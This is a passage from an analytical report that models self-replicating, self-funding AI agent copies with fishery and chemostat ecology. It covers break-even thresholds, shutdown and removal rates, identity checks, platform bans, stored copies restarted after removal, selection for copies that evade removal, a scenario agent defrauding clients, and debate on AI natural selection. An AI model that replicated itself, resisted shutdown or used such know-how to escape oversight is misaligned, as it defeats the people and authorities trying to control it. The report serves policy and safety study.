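Cooperation over money also raises the question of how many copies a lineage should have. If each copy spends its own surplus on reproduction, the copies multiply until no surplus is left, an outcome economists know from fishing.

The Canadian economist Scott Gordon studied the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in 1951. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) reports that he found poor fishermen whose catches hadn't risen for years, although the numbers of fishermen and traps had grown substantially. Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) explained why the sea yields no economic rent, meaning income beyond all costs. People deciding whether to start fishing look at the average catch per boat and ignore the fish their boat will take from the others. Boats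 therefore keep joining until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat. A single owner of the fishing ground would stop adding boats much earlier, when one more would add less to the value of the total catch than it cost.

In the original example, with its pool of open tasks, copies are the boats. The lineage's surplus per hour is its total income minus $3 of upkeep for each copy. Using the task-pool equation to express both in terms of the number of open tasks gives

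surplus = 430 − 0.4R − 30,000/R

The maximum is at R = √75,000, or about 274 open tasks, which corresponds to 172 copies.

| Copies | Income per hour | Upkeep per hour | Surplus per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $458 | $300 | $158 |
| 172 | $726 | $515 | $211 |
| 250 | $881 | $750 | $131 |
| 308 | $925 | $925 | $0 |

The last of the 308 copies to join earns $3 an hour, which just covers its upkeep. But about $2.49 of that would otherwise have gone to other copies, so it raises the lineage's income by only 51 cents. With 172 copies, a newcomer earns $4.23 and takes $1.23 from the others, so it adds $3, exactly its upkeep.

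Free copying does less harm in a task market than open access can do in a fishery, because overfishing can leave too few fish to breed, while clients post the same number of tasks however quickly copies take them. Gordon's equations also left out breeding. Parent and colleagues found that three years later the biologist Milner Schaefer connected those equations to a model of how fish populations grow.

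### Whether restraint lasts

A lineage that stops at 172 copies leaves 274 tasks open, and other lineages can take them. *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* attributes the whole problem of shared resources to non-exclusive rights of use. A shared purse lets a lineage control its own copies, but it doesn't give the lineage exclusive rights to the task pool.

If one copy changes its instructions, it can keep its own earnings and copy itself freely. At first it earns $4.23 an hour, enough for its branch to double in 113 hours. If the loyal copies hold their number at 172, the branch grows until it has about 137 members and only 75 tasks are open. All the copies then just break even, and the $211 surplus is gone. A rival lineage could do the same, and one with an R* below 75 would then eliminate the loyal copies. Restraint therefore lasts only while the lineage can prevent defection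 and no competitor can survive on the tasks the lineage leaves open.

The platform is better placed to act as the owner because it controls who can see the tasks. If it charged each copy $1.23 an hour for access, free copying would stop at 172 copies and the platform would collect the $211.

Copies can also defect by using shared knowledge without adding to it. Suppose a copy spends 10 cents an hour writing up what it learns. If each copy has its own wallet, one that only reads can spend that money on reproduction instead, and the ratio of readers to writers doubles about every two months. In the earlier example with 1,000 tasks an hour, acceptance would then depend on the number of writers. As writers fell from 2,450 to 463, the total population would shrink only from 2,450 to about 2,000. With any fewer writers, no copy could cover its upkeep, and the lineage would collapse.

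Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, observed a similar hidden weakness in yeast that releases an enzyme to break down table sugar. About 99% of the resulting food drifts away to other cells. Cheats, which don't make the enzyme, spread until only 9% of cells were producing it, yet the population was less than 10% smaller than one of producers alone. When the researchers diluted the cultures 32,000-fold for one day, instead of the usual 667-fold, all six cultures of producers survived and all six mixed cultures died out.

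Yeast producers persist among cheats because they keep about 1% of the food they release, which gives them an advantage when food is scarce. A copy that writes notes would need a similar private benefit, such as being the first to use its own discoveries. Dividing the population into groups might also help. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) found in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* that a collapse caused by cheats can help bacterial cooperation survive if the population is spatially divided. Each group of copies, though, would have to exceed the critical size on its own.

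### Shared, separate and taxed wallets

Of the three wallet arrangements that Qu and colleagues describe, the shared wallet is the best suited to restraint, because whoever controls it can refuse to pay for a 173rd copy. A copy also gains nothing by keeping its discoveries secret or spending less on notes, since the money saved goes into the shared wallet. The weakness is theft. Qu and colleagues warn that attackers may use hidden instructions to trick an agent into transferring funds, and if every copy can spend from the shared wallet without limit, one deceived copy can lose all the money.

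Separate wallets limit such a loss to one copy's savings. But they also bring back free copying, because no copy gains by holding back when others will take the tasks it leaves.

A tax can produce restraint without a shared wallet. Qu and colleagues suggest collecting it only once a copy's own balance passes a set level. A tax of about 55% on a copy's earnings above its running cost would settle the population in the original example at 172 copies and give the developer the full $211 an hour. But it would slow the first doubling from 79 hours to 24 days, so a developer would do better to leave the first copies untaxed. The best rate is also close to the 64% at which the tax would wipe out the lineage.

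Taxed copies are much more vulnerable to defectors than copies that only limit their number. Taxed copies need 274 open tasks to maintain their population, while a branch that has deleted the tax from its code needs only 75. By the R* rule, the untaxed branch displaces every copy that still pays the tax, as well as removing the developer's profit.

A lineage that manages to limit its copying can use its surplus to enter markets that freely copying lineages can't. By saving $211 an hour, it could cover the $92,600 for 463 copies in about 18 days. That is enough copies to reach the critical size in the market where copies need one another's knowledge. Copies that had multiplied until they only broke even would never save that much.

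## Removal, chance, savings and stored copies

So far, the worked example has used a loss rate of 0.5% of copies per hour, so a copy lasts 200 hours on average. Hosts, platforms and governments can raise that rate, much as an experimenter can speed up a chemostat's pump.

The comparison is inexact because a faster pump also brings in more food, while shutting down copies brings in no new tasks. Replacing each lost copy also costs $200, so faster removal takes a growing share of the lineage's income. The number of copies therefore falls much earlier than the number of cells in a chemostat, where most cells remain until the flow nears the washout rate.

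| Removal per hour | Average life of a copy | Open tasks | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 hours | 75 | 308 |
| 1.0% | 100 hours | 200 | 200 |
| 1.2% | 83 hours | 367 | 144 |
| 1.3% | 77 hours | 575 | 92 |
| 1.35% | 74 hours | 783 | 46 |
| 1.4% | 71 hours | 1,000 | 0 |

The population dies out when the removal rate reaches about 1.38% an hour, at which the average copy lasts 72 hours. Authorities can cause this by shutting copies down faster than the survivors can pay for new ones, even if they don't catch every copy.

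### Which changes end the population

The next table makes each quantity in the example twice as bad, one at a time.

| Change | Copies left | The population ends if |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many new tasks | 142 | inflow falls by more than 92% |
| Twice the removal rate | 200 | removal exceeds 1.38% an hour |
| Twice the start-up cost | 200 | a new copy costs more than $552 |
| Twice the running cost | 0 | running cost exceeds $3.76 an hour |
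| Half the pay | 0 | expected pay falls below $6.30 |

Halving the inflow reduces the number of copies more than doubling the removal rate does, but it leaves the lineage much further from extinction. With the inflow halved, a copy alone with an untouched pool still earns $4.55 an hour, down from $4.76, because it spends so little time searching. The inflow limits how many copies can share the work, but has little effect on what the first few earn until the inflow is close to zero.

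Costs have much less room to rise. The lone copy earns $4.76 an hour and needs $3, so the lineage dies out if its upkeep rises by more than $1.76 an hour, whether the money goes on rent or on replacements. Above a removal rate of 1.5% an hour, the lineage dies out even with unlimited tasks.

The 72-hour limit depends heavily on the start-up cost. If a new copy needed only $20, the lineage could survive even if copies lasted just over seven hours on average. Removal hardly matters yet for agents like sami, whose income was far below its running cost, because they would run out of money anyway.

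A single large shutdown has little lasting effect. If hosts shut down 90% of the 308 copies in one day, the remaining 31 would find plenty of work and number 200 again in about ten days. Repeated sweeps can end the population, but less frequent sweeps must find a larger share of the copies. In addition to the usual losses, a daily sweep would have to find about 19% of copies, a weekly one 77%, and a monthly one 99.8%.

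### Identity checks for compute customers

Identity checks by cloud companies make AI copies harder to start and easier to trace. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The United States does not seem to have adopted the rule. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) notes that it would also apply to foreign resellers of US cloud services.

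VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* lists what a company would have to collect, including each customer's name, address, source of payment and the internet addresses they connect from. The company would also need a procedure for refusing or closing accounts it couldn't verify. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has an interest in the rule, but it acknowledged that the proposal was not final in May 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, also lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

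The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires data centres, among others, to find out whether companies from China and certain other countries own or control their customers. The rule has a different purpose, which is to stop those companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they can't freely buy. Before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering that kind of remote access, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

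The threshold for the new licence requirement is far too high to affect a single copy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of a chip's computing power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, so a copy that rented eight would reach about 1% of the threshold.

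The rule may still affect small customers indirectly. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that when one compute provider blocked access from the listed countries, it also strengthened its identity reviews for all customers.

In the model, a check at sign-up raises the start-up cost, which affects short-lived customers most. Suppose opening an account cost $200 in fees and paperwork. A business that kept the account for two years would pay about a cent an hour for it. The example copies, which last 200 hours, would pay a dollar an hour, and their number would fall to 200. If the check required a real person to take responsibility for each account, the lineage could grow only as fast as it found willing people.

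### Rules on automated accounts

Work platforms have gone further than governments. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks that need human judgement, warns that anyone who uses bots to answer them may lose their account and forfeit its balance. A copy penalised this way would lose the savings in its account as well as its access to work there.

Upwork's terms, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, subject accounts to identity verification at registration and "periodically thereafter", and the checks can include government documents. Upwork reports that in 2025 it added more tests at sign-in to stop bots and increased the number of freelancers with verified identities. The EU agency Eurofound reports that Upwork also strengthened its rules on AI use that September.

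In July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Upwork began a trial in which invited users can connect AI agents to their accounts. An agent may read information and draft proposals and messages without asking each time, but it can't move money or finalise a contract on its own. A copy therefore can't complete a sale there unless it works for a person Upwork has identified.

Online marketplaces are adding restrictions too. Rijo (2026) reports in *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing* that Etsy now bars bot-generated listings and will expand its removals of listings that break the rules. Morton (2026) reports in *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* that the US terms of Depop, a clothing marketplace, will restrict AI agents starting in January 2027.

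A ban that keeps copies off a platform reduces the inflow of tasks open to them, so it mainly makes the population smaller. Closing accounts after copies have started work raises the removal rate if the copies can't continue without their accounts, and that can end the population.

Qu and colleagues favour measures of this kind, which change the conditions agents operate in. They suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated compute rental, adding costs to fully automated participation, and checking that participants are human where it matters. But they also argue that central control by cloud companies, platforms or governments can only make self-funding agents rarer, because the agents can run in several countries and hold their own money.

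The model supports that argument only in part. Control that is far from complete can still end a population if it keeps a copy's average life below the threshold. But it has to do this in every market where copies can rent machines and reach clients, because a lineage can persist in any one of them where removal is slow. Enforcement would probably also have to be much faster than it is now. The publishing site dev.to took about 30 days to ban sami, ten times as long as the 72 hours in the example.

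### Bad luck in a small population

The growth equation describes averages, so it leaves out the chance that a single copy disappears before it starts another. A birth-death process includes that chance. In the untouched pool, each copy has a chance b = 0.0138 per hour of starting a new copy and a chance m = 0.005 per hour of disappearing, independently of the others.

Let q be the probability that one copy's line eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to the copy is removal with probability m/(b + m), which ends the line. Otherwise it starts another copy, and then both lines must die out, which has probability q². So

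q = m/(b + m) + [b/(b + m)]q²

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = m/b. If copies disappear faster than they start new ones, extinction is certain. Otherwise, the probability of extinction is m/b, which here is 0.005/0.0138, or about 0.36. More than a third of single copies would therefore leave no lasting lineage, even in a market that could support 308 copies. If there are five copies at the start, extinction requires all five lineages to fail, which has a probability of 0.36⁵, or about 0.006.

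The process assumes that a copy can start another at any moment. If each copy must save its own $200 first, the risk rises to 0.44 for one copy and 0.016 for five. The risk for five copies is also much higher if they share a cloud account, because closing that account would remove them all at once.

Chance matters more when the copying rate is closer to the removal rate. At twice the removal rate, a line started by one copy has a 72% chance of dying out in the birth-death process, and a line started by five has a 20% chance. A developer would have to start 15 copies to bring the risk below 1%.

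Even an established population can be too small to last. If 90% of the tasks disappeared, about eight copies would remain, and they would last about five months on average. At a removal rate of 1.35% an hour, 46 copies remain, nearly six times as many, but they would still last less than a year on average. They earn so little above their upkeep that they barely recover from one loss before the next. With 308 copies and the original removal rate, extinction from independent chance losses is practically impossible.

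### Savings as a food store

Monod's equation ties growth to the food around a cell at that moment, but many algae can keep growing for a while after their food runs out. The marine biologist Michael Droop studied this in the 1960s with an alga that needs vitamin B12. In the model that bears his name, growth depends on the amount of nutrient inside the cell, called the cell quota Q:

μ(Q) = μ_∞(1 − Q_min/Q)

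Q_min is the smallest quota a cell can live on, and growth stops there. With a very large store, the growth rate approaches μ_∞. Uptake fills the store, and division shares it between the daughter cells. A cell that holds four times the minimum can therefore divide twice after its food runs out, leaving four cells with just enough nutrient each.

A copy's savings are a similar store, but the copy spends them just to keep running and stops when they are gone. In Droop's model, by contrast, an alga at its minimum quota stops growing but stays alive.

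Modest savings are enough to cover ordinary bad luck. With 75 tasks open, finding and doing one takes 3 hours and 20 minutes and costs $6.67. If tasks pay $20 and clients accept half the results, a copy either gains $13.33 or loses $6.67 on each attempt. A copy that starts with $20 and saves everything it earns has a 24% chance of going broke at some point, even though it makes a profit on average. If it starts with $60, the chance is about 1%.

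A copy needs much larger savings to survive a long gap in income. If it spends $2 an hour, it needs $336 to get through a week without work. If every new copy received that much on top of its usual $200, and lost it all on removal, the start-up cost would rise to $536. The market would then support only about 57 copies instead of 308, so a reserve this large can bring the lineage close to extinction even when work is steady.

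A copy can save money by doing less during the gap, as Conway Research's automatons do. If it cut its spending to 50 cents an hour, it would need only $84 for the week, and the market would support about 261 copies. A shared wallet would also help, because the savings would survive the loss of any one copy. But neither measure prevents removal, and without income to pay for replacements, the lineage would lose more than half its copies during the week.

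### Stored copies

Some bacteria survive starvation by forming spores, which shut down almost all activity for years until food returns. A copy can shut down completely and cost almost nothing to store. The trillion-weight model described earlier takes up 500 gigabytes. At an assumed storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping the file costs $10 a month, while running the model on eight rented processors costs about $17,500 a month. A copy that buys inference from a provider needs to store only its program and notes.

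Stored copies are sheltered from removal, like the film of bacteria on a chemostat wall. But the film keeps releasing cells on its own, whereas a stored copy does nothing until a person or a running program starts it and pays the start-up cost. Unlike a spore, a stored copy also can't detect when the resources it needs have returned.

Whether a restarted copy can found a lasting lineage depends on the threshold. In the untouched example market, it has a 64% chance of doing so, and the chance that four separate attempts, at $200 each, would all fail is less than 2%. A lineage whose copies depend on one another's knowledge might need to restart with hundreds of copies. If hosts removed 2% of copies an hour, every restarted lineage would eventually die out, but someone who restarted one copy a day would still keep about seven running on average, for $200 a day.

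The threshold therefore determines whether a population of active copies can persist, but the lineage isn't extinct while anyone can restart it. Deleting every stored version is hardly realistic for agents built from public software and published weights. Conway Research's program, for example, is open-source, so anyone can launch a new automaton after the last one has stopped. To keep such a market free of copies, authorities would have to maintain a high removal rate for as long as the market could support copies.

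Stored copies become less useful over time. Accounts close, clients find other sellers, and competitors move to better models while the stored one stays the same. A copy that could cover its costs when it was saved might find too little work a year later, even if nobody tried to shut it down.

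## How selection moves the threshold

So far, this report has treated each lineage's break-even level, R*, as fixed. But a new copy may start with better notes, a cheaper model or a different pricing rule than its parent, and pass these on to its own offspring. Microbes in a chemostat also evolve, and in long runs they usually come to live on less nutrient.

### Evolution in a chemostat

In a culture at steady state, a mutant that grows slightly faster than the other cells at the current nutrient level will increase in number. Its descendants lower the nutrient level until the original cells can't divide as fast as the pump washes them out. The next successful mutant must be able to persist at an even lower nutrient level.

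Brewing researchers use this selection to improve yeast. *In vivo recombination of Saccharomyces eubayanus maltose-transporter genes yields a chimeric transporter* describes a culture that left 13.2 grams per litre of the sugar maltotriose unused when the flow began, and 7.0 after 121 days, or about 125 generations. In *Evolutionary Engineering in Chemostat Cultures for Improved Maltotriose Fermentation Kinetics*, Brickwedde, van den Broek and colleagues (2017) ran four chemostats with a lager yeast and obtained populations that left as little as a fifth as much maltotriose as the parent strain.

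The trait that lets a mutant win depends on the dilution rate (D), as *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* points out. In the earlier example, where the maximum growth rate is 1.0 per hour, a mutant with a 10% higher maximum lowers the leftover nutrient by 17% at D = 0.5 and by half at D = 0.9. A mutant with a 10% lower half-saturation constant lowers it by 10% at both dilution rates.

The most thorough measurements come from Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*. They kept the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* in small chemostats for about 285 generations. They grew a sample from each of five starting populations under each of seven sets of conditions, including shortages of phosphorus, nitrogen and light. Then they grew ancestors and descendants side by side at ten levels of each resource, fitted Monod's curve,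 and calculated R* at the chemostats' dilution rate.

| Scarce resource | Change in R* for that resource |
|---|---|
| Phosphorus | fell in all five populations, by 43% to 85% |
| Nitrogen | fell in two (14% and 34%), no clear change in two, rose in one (47%) |
| Light | no clear change in three, rose in two (12% and 28%) |

So scarcity lowers a population's R* only if useful heritable differences arise. They evidently did when phosphorus was scarce, even though four of the five populations each descended from a single cell and had to rely on new mutations. Improving on one resource did not detectably worsen a population's use of the others.

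The R* rule implies that if competitors affect one another only through one resource, and its level is steady, only a variant with a lower R* can invade. Each successful invasion therefore leaves less of the resource than before.

The argument fails if competitors affect one another in ways other than using up the shared resource. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* discusses yeast and *E. coli* that coexisted on one food because of inhibitory compounds. A type that poisons its rivals might win despite a higher R*. The argument also fails if supply fluctuates, because growth when supply is high then matters too.

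### Which changes spread among copies

In the LessWrong scenario *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, Agent A keeps getting stuck in loops when it debugs code. It instructs its first offspring to log every error and attempted fix, and the offspring solves a bug with half the tokens. The instruction is heritable and makes the offspring cheaper to run.

The next table shows how several such changes affect the worked example, which starts with 308 copies and 75 open tasks. Each change is a 10% improvement that all of a copy's descendants inherit.

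| Improvement of 10% | New R* | Time for the variant to double relative to other copies |
|---|---|---|
| Higher expected pay per attempt | 60 | 19 days |
| Lower running cost | 64 | 29 days |
| Fewer hours per task | 65 | 30 days |
| Faster search | 68 | 51 days |
| Lower start-up cost | 69 | 52 days |
| Lower removal rate | 69 | 58 days |

A variant that wastes fewer steps usually saves both money and time. If it saves 10% of each, its R* falls to 56 and its numbers double relative to the rest in 15 days.

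Like the cheap rival lineage, an offspring that switches to a cheaper model can spread even if it wins less work. If the switch halves the offspring's running cost, its R* is below 75 as long as its expected pay per attempt falls by less than a third.

Selection is slow when the advantage is small. A variant with 10% lower running costs, starting as one copy among 308, would take about eight months to make up half the population and 14 months to reach 99%. It would probably die out before spreading that far. At 75 open tasks, it starts new copies at 0.6% an hour and loses them at 0.5%, so its line has a five in six chance of dying out under the birth-death formula. A lineage whose copies share notes can avoid both the delay and the risk, because every copy can adopt the improvement at once.

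Lower bids can instead raise R*. If a copy cuts its price by 10%, its expected pay falls to $9, and it comes out ahead if the lower price wins it work more than a third faster. But it takes that work from other copies. Once they all charge the lower price, none of them finds work faster than before, R* has risen from 75 to 100, and the market supports 270 copies instead of 308. The general result doesn't apply here because copies that underbid one another interact through price as well as through the task pool.

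Each further 10% price cut needs a larger gain in work to be profitable, 43% for the second and 63% for the third. Undercutting would normally stop there or soon after. But if clients always took the lowest bid, a copy could profit from undercutting at any expected pay above $6, while a lineage whose copies all charge the same price needs about $6.30 to survive. Selection could then push the whole lineage below its survival threshold, unless copies raised their prices again as rivals disappeared.

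### Cheaper models for every lineage

Developers also lower R* for every lineage that can use a new model when they release one that is cheaper or better. If a provider made the example copies 10% cheaper to run, R* would fall to 64 and the population would grow to about 334. Selection takes over a year to reach the same end point. No lineage would displace another, and competing companies would gain as well.

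A change in the number of open tasks could come from a new model release or from selection among the copies, and the count alone can't distinguish them. Bernhardt and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by growing ancestors and descendants under identical conditions. A researcher could likewise run a stored copy from a year ago on today's model at today's prices. If it broke even at the same number of open tasks as current copies, the change would be due to the developers' new model. If it needed more open tasks to break even, the lineage itself would have improved.

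So far, developers' improvements must account for nearly all the change in what agents can earn, because few agents have supported themselves long enough to leave descendants, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index has doubled about every three months.

### Machines that make more machines

A lineage can also spread by putting more of its output into reproduction. The economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices can prevent this. In their model, firms use machines and electricity to produce output, and the supply of electricity is fixed. Each machine's software contains a number x, and the machine turns its first x units of output into new machines and the rest into consumption goods. It installs its own software on every machine it makes, so x is both its number of offspring and an inherited trait. People can't edit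 the software, but firms decide how much electricity each machine gets.

Suppose total output is 9HE/(H + E), where H is the number of machines and E, the amount of electricity, is fixed at one unit. Consumption is greatest with two machines. Each produces three units, one of which replaces it, so x = 1 and people consume four units in all. With eight machines, each produces only the one unit needed to replace it, so people consume nothing.

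Ely and Szentes look for competitive equilibria, in which prices clear every market and firms make no profit. They call an equilibrium stable if a few miscopied machines can't outgrow the others. The outcome depends on what buyers know about the software.

If the software is fully transparent, each version can have its own price. Suppose machines with x above 1 sell for nothing. In the example, a firm with an x = 1.1 machine would use $2 of electricity to make 1.1 worthless machines and $1.90 of consumption goods. The firm would lose money, so it leaves the machine unplugged and the variant disappears. But if all versions sell at the same price, firms have no reason to unplug the variant, and it spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that stable, efficient equilibria exist under transparency, but other equilibria remain vulnerable to such variants.

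If buyers can't tell versions apart at all, every machine gets the same electricity. The x = 1.1 machines then make 1.1 copies each generation while the others make one, so no efficient equilibrium is stable. The stable equilibrium is the equivalent of the eight machines, with electricity spread so thinly that no machine can make more than one copy, whatever its software.

The surprising case lies in between. Buyers see how many machines the seller's machine produced, plus or minus a random error of at most d. Any signal between 1 − d and 1 + d could come from an ordinary machine, so machines with such a signal all sell at the ordinary price. Even if firms scrapped every machine with a higher signal, a variant's growth per generation would be at least

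x × G(1 + d − x)

where G gives the probability that the error is below a given value. As x rises above 1, the first factor rises in proportion, but the chance of detection at first hardly rises at all, because errors near the maximum are rare. A variant that cheats slightly enough therefore always spreads. Ely and Szentes conclude that with any lack of transparency, however small, the only stable equilibrium leaves no human consumption.

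The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. If errors follow a triangular distribution with d = 0.1, a variant that makes 5% too many machines shrinks, while one that makes 1% too many grows by about 0.5% a generation and doubles in roughly 140 generations. If signals were ten times as precise, the most successful variant would need nearly 14,000 generations to double. Better monitoring could therefore delay the catastrophe for a very long time, though the theorem would still hold.

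The result depends on several strong assumptions. The first is that errors become vanishingly rare as their size approaches the limit, d. If all errors up to d were equally likely and d were below one half, the formula would fall below 1 and the proof would fail. The second is that buyers see only one signal for each machine and don't know its ancestry. With the triangular errors, buyers could detect a 1% excess using a couple of hundred signals from related machines. The model also assumes that there is no regulator and no way to repair software. The assumption about ancestry seems the least realistic, since developers and hosts keep records.

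The two outcomes resemble a fishery with a single owner and one with open access. But in a task market, a copy must satisfy a client before it has money to reproduce, and clients get more work done as R* falls. Free copying in this market eliminates the developer's profit, whereas in Ely and Szentes's economy it eliminates the consumption goods.

Clients lose this protection when they can't judge what they are buying. In the LessWrong scenario, Agent S persuades clients to pay 20% in advance, does no work, and replicates dozens of times before the platforms notice.

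### Help from people after a failure

People can also influence which systems multiply by choosing which ones to help. In their November 2026 model, Lo and Zhao call an AI instance aligned if it spends some of its resources on serving people, and self-directed if it spends everything on making more instances. A valuable service can still die out, because when people prosper, they support all AI lineages, including those that contributed nothing.

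Failures that stop a whole lineage at once change what selection favours, because people then decide which instances to restore. If people prefer aligned instances, some aligned behaviour slows a lineage's growth in normal times but saves it from near-extinction after a failure. Because growth compounds, avoiding one such loss can outweigh many cycles of slightly slower growth.

When people help only after failures, the share of aligned behaviour that maximises long-run growth is

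p/z − (1 − p)(1 − s + y)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and never more than one. Here p is the chance of a common failure in each cycle, and z is the fraction of resources that the service costs. People restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. The lineage's own capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity, is y.

With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, the share is 20% if people never make mistakes and the lineage can't restore itself. If people are right 95% of the time, the share is 15%. If the lineage also has a tenth of people's capacity for restoration, it drops to 4%. The share is zero if accuracy is below about 86%, or if y is at least about 0.20, however accurate people are.

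Copies that pay for their own compute would probably be past that last limit, since they can use their own money to restart stored versions on another host. In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages can also invest in their own recovery. Once that investment gives more protection per unit of resources than serving people does, the fastest-growing lineage drops its aligned behaviour entirely.

People may also stop making the effort to tell aligned instances from self-directed ones, because if everyone shares the benefits, those who skip the effort do better. Penalties can replace rewards for a time, but if evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties may favour instances that only appear aligned or that evade control. Lo and Zhao find that even where some aligned behaviour survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline.

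The model gives a more encouraging result for help that people pay for in normal times. If the extra reward for aligned behaviour, such as payment for good work, covers its cost, the whole lineage becomes aligned. Clients pay nothing for other behaviour that people want from copies, such as accepting a shutdown, so the case for expecting it would have to rest entirely on the insurance argument.

### Whether AI systems undergo natural selection

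Selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that some variants reproduce more than others. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition in the AI market already amounts to selection and will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply that meeting the minimal definition isn't enough. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and that AI developers choose with foresight, much as people did when domesticating animals. Developers can select for docility, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. But Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be gravely dangerous.

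Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (April 2026). In their "breeder" scenarios people control reproduction, and in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. They are less confident that breeders can keep control. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk, which didn't affect the farmers' control over them, but developers select AI for intelligence, which may affect theirs. Open models also have many users who copy and modify them for their own purposes.

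Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of breeding chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control, and that selection by many people with different aims still counts as breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex systems can test only behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting.

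Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, note that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. For copies that buy their own compute, the break-even condition is a good candidate for that measure. A lineage that can't cover its upkeep survives only while a sponsor chooses to pay for it. Once it earns enough to replace its losses, it can persist without a sponsor's approval.

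Clients still select copies for good, cheap work, so Boudry might count them as breeders. But unlike a dog breeder, who sees the whole dog, a client who orders a poster sees only the poster. Clients therefore have no influence on how a copy responds when a host tries to close its account, even though that response affects the removal rate and so R*.

Both sides expect removal efforts to favour copies that evade them. In the example, a variant removed at half the usual rate doubles in number relative to other copies in 12 days. If hosts doubled the usual rate to 1% an hour, this doubling would take six days. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus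 software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe.

The threshold model suggests that control need not be perfect if it is fast enough, because a shrinking population has few chances to evolve. At a removal rate of 2% an hour, 100 copies in the untouched market would start about 220 more before the last one disappeared. To save the lineage, one of these would have to cut its removal rate by nearly a third. At 5% an hour, they would start only about 38, and one would have to cut its rate by almost three-quarters. Slow removal that leaves a population alive gives it more chances to evolve, since the 200 copies that survive a rate of 1% an hour start two new ones every hour for as long as the market lasts.
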